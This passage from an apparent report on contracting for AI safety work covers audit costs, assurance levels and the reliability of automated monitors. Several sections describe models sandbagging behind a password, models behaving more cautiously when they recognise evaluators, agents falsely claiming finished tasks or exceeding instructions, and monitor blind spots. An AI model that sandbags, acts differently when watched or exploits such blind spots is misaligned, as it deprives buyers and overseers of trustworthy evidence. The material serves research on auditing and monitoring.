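So far we have assumed that the buyer knows what the safety work costs but not whether the contractor did it. Often the buyer does not know the cost either. A developer may know that its model is easy to make safe and still charge as if the work were hard. Economists call this problem adverse selection, or hidden information, as distinct from moral hazard, which involves hidden actions.

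White and Hanley examine both problems in a model of farmers who protect native bush. A farmer supplies land, which the agency can observe cheaply, and effort, such as weeding, which it can hardly observe. Land and effort together improve the bush by a predictable amount. Four in five farmers have a low cost of giving up land, the rest have a high cost, and each farmer knows their own cost.

If the agency knows what the farmer knows, paying for inputs costs the same as paying for outputs and has the same result. The agency can work out the cheapest mix of land and effort and require it, or it can require the improvement that this mix would produce and let the farmer find the same mix.

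If the agency does not know a farmer's costs, a low-cost farmer can pretend to have high costs and collect the higher payment. To prevent this, the agency has to pay low-cost farmers more than their costs, which economists call a rent, and make the contract for high-cost farmers less tempting to them. Low-cost farmers have their advantage in land, so under an input contract the agency asks high-cost farmers for much less land, 12.9 hectares instead of 14.2, and only slightly less effort. Under an output contract the agency can only ask for less improvement, and the farmer chooses the cheapest way to cut land and effort. The rent is larger because the agency cannot target land specifically.

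The case study uses figures based on the same part of Western Australia to show how much each problem matters. Social welfare here means the value of the improvement minus all costs, including the cost of raising the tax money.

| Contract | What the agency does not know | Social welfare | Rent of a low-cost farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs or output | Nothing | $13,636 | $0 |
| Inputs | Farmer's costs | $13,556 | $928 |
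| Output | Farmer's costs | $13,553 | $1,008 |
| Land and output | Farmer's costs and effort | $13,556 | $928 |
| Inputs, with checks on effort | Farmer's costs and effort | $13,233 | $894 |

The difference between paying for inputs and paying for output is only $3, while having to check effort directly costs $323. In that case the agency checks around 30% of the time and fines farmers for any effort they promised but did not supply. The fine, multiplied by the chance of a check, must at least equal what the farmer would save by doing a little less. A higher fine would therefore allow fewer checks, if the farmer could pay it.

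The contract on land and output requires no checks on effort. Once the agency has fixed how much land the farmer sets aside and how much the bush must improve, only one level of effort will produce that improvement on that land, so the farmer has to supply it. White and Hanley recommend this kind of mixed contract when one input is hard to observe, because it relies on things that are difficult to fake.

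The trick assumes that land and effort determine the result exactly. Work doesn't determine exactly whether rare AI incidents happen, but the trick might help with frequent results. A buyer could require a fixed number of hours of outside testing, which is easy to verify, and a low rate of rule violations over thousands of conversations, and let the contractor decide how hard to work on everything else. Even then, a low violation rate would make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the contractor had skipped work.

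A simple price for each unit of improvement, with no fixed fee and no required amount, did worst. In a slightly altered version of the case, it lowered welfare by about a tenth and left farmers with rents of roughly $8,000 to $11,000. The price has to cover the last and most expensive unit, and the agency pays that same price for the cheaper units too.

When a contract runs over several periods, a farmer who reveals low costs in the first period may get a worse offer in the second, and so has a reason to hide them. White and Hanley suggest that the agency promise in advance not to use what it learns to make any farmer worse off, and renegotiate only where both sides gain. In their example, this adds only $11 to a welfare of $40,628. An AI buyer that cuts its fee every time a contractor finds a cheaper way to make a system safe would teach contractors to hide such discoveries.

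### Agreements that no court enforces

Fines and bonuses work only if someone can enforce them. *Conservation Agreements* (Gjertsen, Groves and colleagues, 2021) studies deals between environmental groups and local communities in places where courts offer little help. Each side keeps its promises only because it expects to deal with the other again.

In each period of the model, the group first pays the community. The community then either protects a resource, such as a forest, or exploits it for a quick gain. At the same time, the group decides whether to pay for a check. If the community exploited the forest, a check reveals the damage with a fixed probability, called the check's accuracy here. A community that protected the forest always passes. The group has no other way to learn what happened until much later.

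Checking in every period would waste money, so the group checks at random, just often enough to make exploitation unprofitable. If the checks are less accurate, the group has to check more often to keep the same chance of catching the community. The relationship also becomes less valuable, so each side has less to lose by breaking the agreement.

The second effect can be large. In the illustration below, the community would gain 1 by exploiting the forest, protection is worth 5 to the group, and a check costs 1. The two sides have equal bargaining power, and each values a payment in the next period at 90% of the same payment now. The results come from the formulas in Gjertsen and colleagues' paper.

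| Illustration (invented numbers): chance that a check reveals damage | Share of periods in which the group checks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 45% | The agreement collapses |

In this model, lowering the accuracy of checks from 100% to 80% does the group little harm. At 50%, the group has to check seven times as often as with a perfect check, and at 45% no frequency of checking can sustain the agreement. A buyer that saves money with a weaker monitor might therefore notice no harm for a while, then lose the contractor's cooperation entirely. The model leaves out false alarms, which AI monitors do raise. A contractor that loses money to a false alarm after good work has another reason to give up on the agreement.

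The buyer is also tempted to skip checks. A group that trusts the community would rather save the cost of checking, but if it never checks, the community has no reason to protect the forest. In the model, the agreement deals with this by making the group pay the most in the next period if it did not check, less if it checked and found nothing wrong, and least if it found damage. If the group can hire an outsider to check at an announced frequency, it needs fewer checks, and the agreement is worth more to the two sides together. An AI buyer could do the same by signing a contract with an independent auditor before the safety work begins, so the contractor knows the audits will take place.

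In 2006, Conservation International made a deal with the Chumnoab Commune in Cambodia to protect 6,555 hectares of forest and its wildlife. The commune would get water buffalo, a teacher's salary, a school building and money for patrols, at a cost of about $8,760 a year, or $1.34 per hectare. The government's forestry administration joined the villagers' patrols every month, and a larger team was to assess the whole area once a year. If three or more families broke the rules, the commune would lose half of the next year's benefits.

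During the first agreement, villagers cleared some forest. The commune first claimed the boundaries had been unclear, then admitted breaking the deal. Instead of applying the penalty, the two sides negotiated. The families responsible could farm the cleared land for one season before it became protected again. The commune accepted protection for another area and received half as many buffalo, and it kept to the next two agreements. Gjertsen and colleagues count this case and one on whale habitat in Mexico as successes, and a third, on an endangered deer in Laos, as a failure. Three cases are too few to test the theory, but the Cambodian one shows that a broken contract can lead to a better one if both sides want to continue.

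AI buyers and suppliers often have long relationships too, and the threat of losing a large customer may be stronger than any fine the contract allows. It works for breaches that are small compared with the value of future business. Leaked medical records can't be made private again, unlike a cleared field, which the Cambodian commune could return to forest.

The possibility of permanent damage does not always weaken an agreement. In an extension of the model, exploitation may destroy the resource for good. This risk makes the community more careful if it has enough bargaining power to get a large share of the future benefits, because it would lose them. An AI developer has the same reason for care if it expects a disaster to end its business, but not if it expects to survive or is already close to bankruptcy.

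### Two experiments in India

In *Incentives Work* (2012), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan tested a cheap automated check on teachers in village schools in Rajasthan, where absence was common. In about half of 113 schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the date and time. The teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools, a drop of about half, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

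The teacher attendance results are good evidence for paying for an action when a machine can check it accurately and the buyer knows that it helps. Teachers have to be present to teach, and it is hard to fake attendance in a time-stamped photograph. The photographs did not show how well anyone taught, but in these schools attendance alone was enough to improve learning. For AI, the equivalent would be a time-stamped record that a test took place. It would help most where contractors skip tests altogether, and much less where they run the tests and ignore the results.

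Mohanan and colleagues compared the two kinds of payment in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (2021), an experiment with maternity-care providers in India. Some providers could earn bonuses for following good practice, and others for good results among their patients. Both reduced heavy bleeding after birth by similar amounts. When the bonus depended on results, providers with advanced qualifications tried new methods and did better than the others, but they did no better when it depended on following good practice.

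That fits the main argument for outcome pay, that skilled contractors know things the buyer does not. A leading AI developer probably knows more about its own model than any customer, whereas a small firm that resells the model may do better with a list of required work. But heavy bleeding is common enough to count among each provider's patients. Deaths in childbirth are much rarer, so a bonus for avoiding them would have rewarded luck, like the bonus for an incident-free year.

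## What does an expert audit of an AI system cost, and how reliable is it?

A basic expert audit of a leading AI developer probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. Nobody appears to have measured how often such audits are correct. In the most relevant experiment, the auditors did worse than chance against people trying to fool them.

### How an audit works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what an audit of a frontier developer should involve. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Much of the description is a proposal, but the steps are close to those of audits in other industries.

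The parties first agree on the scope of the audit: which systems and kinds of harm the auditor will examine, and against what standard. If the scope is too narrow, the auditor can misjudge the risk even if every finding is correct. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may cause harm when other software lets it use several tools in sequence. A company's public product may be well protected while an internal version with wider permissions is not. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

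Auditors can also have different levels of access to the system. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access includes the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers set during training). Auditors may also need training records, or a version of the model without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if they failed. A locked-down computing environment can prevent the auditor from leaking the company's secrets and the company from watching the auditor's tests.

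The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes audits that confirm the developer's own assessments from audits that apply independent methods. In the first kind, the auditor checks whether the developer ran its tests properly and drew conclusions that the results support. In the second, the auditor might run a private set of questions, then spend days attacking the system to find failures the questions don't cover. The developer has to promise not to train its models on the questions, and the auditor can plant distinctive text among them to check later whether the developer kept that promise.

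Tests mostly show how the system behaves. To learn whether the contractor did the safety work, auditors have to read release checklists, decision records and incident reports, and then ask staff whether anyone follows the written procedures. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. A million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

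At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report covering the scope, conclusions, reasoning and any recommended repairs. The company can correct factual errors before the report is final. Its board receives the full text, but outsiders may get only a summary. A buyer who wants to tie payment to the report needs to settle in advance which conclusion counts as a pass, because AI evaluators often don't state this.

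### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
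| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
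| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 resembles the outside testing that AI developers already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on their own evidence, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, and can discover sloppy work or cherry-picked results. Neither level is likely to uncover a determined fraud, but a buyer of safety work mostly worries about skipped or half-hearted work, so it probably needs something close to AAL-2.

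In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become feasible within months. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at best, and only with heavy investment. Most outside evaluators at the time had the same access as ordinary customers. They often had only days for an assessment, and rarely more than a few weeks. Some developers updated a model during testing, which made the earlier results useless. Few evaluators looked at how a company made its safety decisions.

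At least one company has since given outside evaluators more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams have. This goes well beyond AAL-1, but METR still lacks the full white-box access that AAL-3 requires, because customer data and the model's architecture remain off limits.

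### What buyers pay

No developer or auditor appears to have published the price of a single frontier audit, and the contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues say their estimates have "very high uncertainty". Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they should know roughly what the work costs, but they also stand to gain from demand for it.

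In July 2025, the British government purchasing office DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial awarded Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract to help UK AISI with research and evaluations (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The office had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million. The notice doesn't include the contract's duration or the number of evaluations, so we can't calculate a price per audit from it. We can't calculate one from UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year either, because that budget also pays for research.

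These prices are far too high for the buyer in the running example. Even an audit that never made a mistake would be worth at most $200,000 to that buyer, the net gain from the safety work, and the cheapest AAL-1 audit costs more than that. A frontier audit makes sense when much larger losses are at stake, or when many customers of the same developer share the bill. Auditing one company's customer-service agent should cost much less than auditing the firm that built the underlying model, but audits of such agents also tend to happen under private contracts.

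### How often auditors get it right

For a contract, an audit's reliability means how often careful contractors pass (*p*) and how often careless ones pass (*q*). In the formula for a pass-or-fail bonus, these two rates determine how much the buyer in the running example could afford to pay for an audit.

| Illustration (invented numbers): careful contractors pass | Careless contractors pass | Most the buyer can pay for the audit |
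|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | $176,000 |
| 70% | 10% | $167,000 |
| 95% | 30% | $108,000 |
| 70% | 30% | $50,000 |

Passing too many careless contractors is the more expensive mistake here. Raising *q* from 10% to 30% reduces the audit's value to the buyer by $69,000, while lowering *p* from 95% to 70% reduces it by only about $10,000. The difference would be smaller with a contractor that dislikes risk.

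To measure *p* and *q*, someone has to plant faults in some systems, leave others clean, and give them all to auditors who do not know which is which. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did this for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do when tested. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

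A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. A contract that paid for passing this audit would have paid only for the sandbagger they missed.

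The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A buyer could still use this training to measure how dangerous a model is, but would need to know which models were sandbagging to decide whether the contractor deserves its bonus.

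Taylor and colleagues say that the experiment is too small to give general error rates. Its conditions were also unusually hard for the auditors, because the first team trained the models specifically to defeat them. A contractor that merely skipped some tests would probably not do this, and its missing test records might reveal the omission. But the auditors could see inside the models, which most outside evaluators can't. In an easier practice round, with simple models and 40 person-hours, the auditors still missed one sandbagger.

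The experiment used only one team of auditors, so it could not show whether different auditors would agree. Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors as something funders should start to measure, and suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access. For now, evaluators use different scoring rules and different ideas of what counts as dangerous, so two competent teams could easily disagree. Even if they agreed, they could both be wrong because they trusted the same misleading documents.

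There also seems to be no count of how often serious faults come to light after an AI system receives a clean audit report, and private reports make one hard to compile. In other industries, financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the Boeing 737 MAX was certified as safe before two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that bad work can pass an inspection, but not how often it does. Academic research on AI audits doesn't provide a failure rate either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and that most had no independent outside auditor.

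Tests can also become less useful over time, because a test that every contractor passes cannot help a buyer decide whom to pay. Many frontier models now score highly on routine hacking tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A Cisco executive told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, companies could be training their models on the test.

### Models that react to the auditor

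Auditors assume that a model behaves the same way with them as with customers. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, tested this by giving models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may not notice the change in behaviour.

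A model that behaves more carefully with auditors than with customers will pass more tests than its behavior with customers justifies. This can happen even if the contractor didn't intend it, and it raises *q* because the contractor can more easily pass the tests without doing the safety work.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strongest for rare, serious harm, which might not appear in a sample of any practical size. For frequent failures, such as wrong answers about refunds, records of ordinary use are probably a better guide than a test the model can recognise.

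### When the system changes after the audit

Even a perfect audit describes the system only as it was during the audit. Developers often change a product without changing its name, by editing its standing instructions, relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some requests to another model. If an auditor tests a customer-service agent that can only look up orders, and the company later lets it issue refunds, the audit report contains no evidence about how the agent handles refunds. Some providers also switch to weaker models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. This has the same effect on customers as the secret swap that Velasevic and colleagues study.

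Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They would check the things that change faster more often. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year and again after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the system's settings and behaviour all the time. The audit certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers and would lapse after any important change, but nobody has yet agreed on which changes are important enough.

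At AAL-2, auditors can use statistical "fingerprints" to check that the model in use is the one they examined. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the new version is dangerous. Fingerprints are also little help in checking the contractor's continuing work, since a contractor could pass an audit in January, stop staffing its incident team in February and serve the same model all year.

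More frequent audits would help, but they multiply the cost. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill would require independent risk evaluations roughly every four months. If each one cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, the yearly total would be $900,000 to $1.8 million. Repeat audits might be somewhat cheaper because the auditors can reuse their tools.

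### Too few auditors

Money alone cannot buy many more audits quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They estimate that at the start of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, had 15 to 20. If METR is still about that size, the six people it placed at Anthropic are 12% to 29% of its staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work.

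Demand for independent AI evaluations is growing fast. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for them, and California passed two laws on evaluators in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). It is much less clear who will pay. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and a computer scientist at Brown University told CNBC that the field still needs "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Without steady income, evaluators will find it hard to hire and train people ahead of demand.

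The shortage may be less severe for simpler audits. The British contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, so more groups want to do this work than just the few well-known evaluators, though some bidders may not have been qualified. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover the whole industry at the lower assurance levels by recruiting from universities and other professions, but could not yet do so at the highest levels.

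If demand grows faster than the number of experts, prices will rise or buyers will have to wait longer. There is no public data on either. Evaluators already choose their work partly by how risky a system is and how much they can learn from it, so an ordinary company with a customer-service agent is a low priority. If the company waits three months, its supplier may have replaced the model it wanted checked. Overworked auditors may also rush their audits, which makes a careless contractor more likely to pass.

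## What does automated monitoring cost, and how reliable is it?

The cheapest monitors cost a fraction of a cent per thousand checks, while the most thorough use a second AI model to read everything the monitored model writes. Paying people to follow up the alarms can easily cost more than either kind of software. Error rates depend heavily on the test. One well-studied monitor missed between 6% and 81% of harmful behaviour across trials.

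### What a monitor reads

Engineers who build monitors use "action" for a single thing an AI agent does, such as deleting a file. We call that a step, because "action" in this report means the contractor's safety work. The deleted file is part of the outcome.

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules to logs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a list of harmless steps, such as searching files, that it can take without further checks. A rule that looks for forbidden steps observes outcomes. But a rule can also check that the contractor's test log has a dated entry for every required test, so rule-based monitors are among the few that can observe actions.

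A trained classifier is a small program that has learned from labelled examples to score text for one kind of harm. A probe is a classifier that scores the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Both monitor outcomes or detect imminent harm. A probe needs access to those internal numbers, so a customer usually has to rely on the provider to run it.

A language model can also grade a conversation or a list of steps against a written policy. It usually grades outcomes. A buyer could instead give it the contractor's test reports and repair records, but it would then be grading paperwork that may not match the work done.

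The fourth kind reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. It can show why the system took a step and so warn of a bad outcome before it happens, but it doesn't show how carefully the contractor worked. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that when a harmful step requires reasoning, this monitoring works only if the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the text in readable form. Written reasoning is most useful when the steps alone are ambiguous, for example when a model does badly on a test and may be sandbagging.

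### What it costs to run

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared a trained classifier with language models for sorting chatbots' refusals into categories. At 2024 prices, the classifier cost about half a cent per thousand checks, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $10, or about 2,000 times as much. The classifier agreed with human judges about as often as the best language model did.

Probes need even less computing, because they reuse numbers the main model has already calculated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

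For a monitor that is itself a language model, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a cost formula that amounts to

cost = *a* × (tokens read) + *b* × *N* × (tokens written)

Here *a* and *b* are the prices per token read and written, and *N* is the number of judgements the monitor averages for each score. The first term can grow quickly. Suppose an agent's record has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole record after every message reads about 5 million. If the price were $1 per million tokens, the cost would rise from 10 cents to about $5. Providers can reduce this cost by storing the text the monitor has already processed.

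Large developers publish few cost figures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring every use of tools by its GPT-6 Astra model "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Anthropic reports only a small number of extra tokens per step for the monitor in Claude Code, and has stopped charging most subscribers for them.

Setting up a monitor takes computing time too, but often not much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a tool for finding false alarms among a monitor's alerts. The tool took 163 seconds to train on one high-end chip, once the input data was ready. Collecting real examples of harm probably costs more, since an agent has to attempt something dangerous and a person has to notice and label it. OpenAI has to train and tune its probes separately for each model, so it pays part of the set-up cost again with every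 new release.

The buyer also needs examples to measure the monitor's errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the standard statistical rule that a tester needs about 3/*x* trials without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *x*. Showing that a monitor misses less than 1% of harmful steps therefore takes about 300 harmful examples, and the monitor has to catch them all.

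### How often monitors are wrong

Claude Code's auto mode is unusually well documented. It replaces the user's approval of risky steps with a language model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons about any step it has flagged. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The first four results in the table come from Anthropic's two reports, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarizes an independent test. The tests used different versions of the monitor.

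| Test of auto mode | Harmful steps missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, after repairs | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in 1,053 coding sessions | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Deliberately borderline cases | 81% |

The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary steps by Anthropic's employees. It wrongly blocked 19.8% in the borderline test, because the testers had put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 52 real cases probably deserve the most weight, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

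A monitor's designers can usually catch more harm by accepting more false alarms. The quick first decision in auto mode missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary steps. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off between models. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed less than some weaker models but raised moderately more false alarms.

A more expensive monitor is not always more accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. If people reviewed the 10% of records that a simple word-based classifier ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% if Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best language model in the test, ranked the records. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

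Vendors often summarise a monitor's accuracy in a single score averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that most of those thresholds would never be used. A buyer would do better to decide how many false alarms it can handle and then ask how much harm each monitor catches at that level. The buyer should also ask which harmless cases the vendor tested the monitor on. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports separate false-alarm tests on random long conversations and on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

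### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI agent takes one million steps, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because harmless steps are so much more common.

| Illustration (invented harm rate): monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
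|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4%, as auto mode did | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

A monitor that catches 90% of the harm must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 11,000 for at least half of its alarms to be real.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in a simulated environment and had a monitor rate the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard, and about 14% for minor problems. It rated no task at the highest level, which is for steps in a wider harmful plan. Outside artificial tests, every alarm OpenAI's monitor has raised at that level has been false.

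If a person spends five minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms in the first row, at $60 an hour, following them up costs about $50,000, or $560 for each real problem. Not every alarm needs a person. When auto mode blocks a step, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm leads to one retry. But a contractor about to lose a bonus because of an alarm will want a person to check it.

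People who review too many alarms also become careless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited supply that runs down as a monitor passes on more cases. In Anthropic's test with the planted commands, the 1,053 paid testers, who had to approve each step, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more approvals. They had nothing of their own at risk and didn't know that the test was about dangerous commands, so a trained reviewer would probably do better.

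### From a million steps to one payment

A monitor can be an excellent basis for a contract even if almost all of its alarms are false, because payment depends on whether the contractor passes at the end of the year rather than on whether any particular alarm is real.

Suppose the safety work in the running example also reduces the number of harmful steps from 500 to 100 per million, and the system takes one million steps during the year. With the monitor that catches 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a careful contractor's system sets off 10,089 alarms on average, and a careless one's about 10,445. If the errors are independent, the total typically varies by only about 100 alarms by chance. A contract that pays the bonus for fewer than 10,267 alarms would therefore pay it to careful contractors about 96% of the time and to careless ones about 4% of the time. The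 contractor's rent would be only about $8,000.

A contract that allowed no alarms would be unworkable. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless step in a million, a careful contractor would have only a 37% chance of getting through the year without a false alarm.

But counting alarms works only if the buyer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate rises from 1% to 1.05%, perhaps because customers start asking about a new subject, the careful contractor gets 500 extra alarms and almost certainly loses its bonus. Monitoring more steps doesn't help, because the extra alarms grow with the number of steps. The buyer would have to keep measuring the false-alarm rate on steps it knows to be harmless, and adjust the pass mark to match.

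### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A general theory supports the favourable half of this result. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies a risk-averse contractor that chooses its action once, after which the buyer receives many independent signals about that action. As the number of signals grows, the buyer's cost approaches what it would pay if it could watch the work directly, and the excess shrinks exponentially. The theory also covers a contractor that changes its behaviour, provided the changes are rare compared with the number of signals.

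How fast the excess shrinks depends on how different the signals look when the contractor skips work. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of signal *x* if the contractor did the work, *Q*(*x*) is its probability if the contractor skipped it, and the sum runs over all possible signals. If there are several ways to skip work, the one that is hardest to detect sets the speed. With enough data, each additional signal multiplies the excess by roughly *e* to the power −*D*. For a check that careful contractors pass 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, *D* is about 0.02, so 100 more checks cut the excess to about an eighth.

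A bonus for passing a threshold achieves the fastest possible rate of convergence, while pay that rises steadily with the score does much worse. The threshold should be lenient because, when data is plentiful, the main waste comes from careful contractors that fail through bad luck. Limited liability slows convergence, because the buyer also has to limit the contractor's rent, but a pass-or-fail bonus remains the best simple contract.

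All of this requires errors to be independent or to become negligible as data accumulates. Checks that share a blind spot, meaning a kind of harm they all miss for the same reason, don't meet this condition. The table applies the pass-or-fail formula to the $200,000 of safety work, assuming a risk-neutral contractor and the weak check above. In the last column, one careless contractor in five has left a fault that the monitor can't detect, so that contractor's results look like those of a careful one.

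| Illustration (invented numbers): checks, and passes needed for the bonus | Expected payment, independent errors | Expected payment, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 check, 1 pass | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| 100 checks, 55 passes | $254,000 | $317,000 |
| 1,000 checks, 550 passes | $200,000 | $250,000 |

Running 1,000 checks almost eliminates the rent if errors are independent, but with the blind spot the rent never falls below $50,000, however many checks the buyer runs.

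Auto mode seems to have this kind of blind spot. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, had not given permission to overwrite the project's history. Running the same monitor on the same request 100 times would probably repeat the mistake. A second monitor helps only if it has different blind spots. Anthropic suggests one that reads the agent's reasoning, which could reveal bad intent behind steps that look harmless.

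Shared errors can also come from what the buyer tells the monitor. In October 2026, Lijo tested AI reviewers on short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up each figure in a stated 3 minutes. A missed error would lose 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of its reviews. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the error rate was 2%, and checked every figure in all reviews when the rate was 10% or more. A partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors in a separate test.

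Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was able to find the errors, since it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

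This was a small experiment by one researcher on one model, and the model's instructions stated the costs. But it shows how a thousand reviews can fail together. If a buyer gives every copy of its monitor the same outdated error rate, they may all stop checking at once.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

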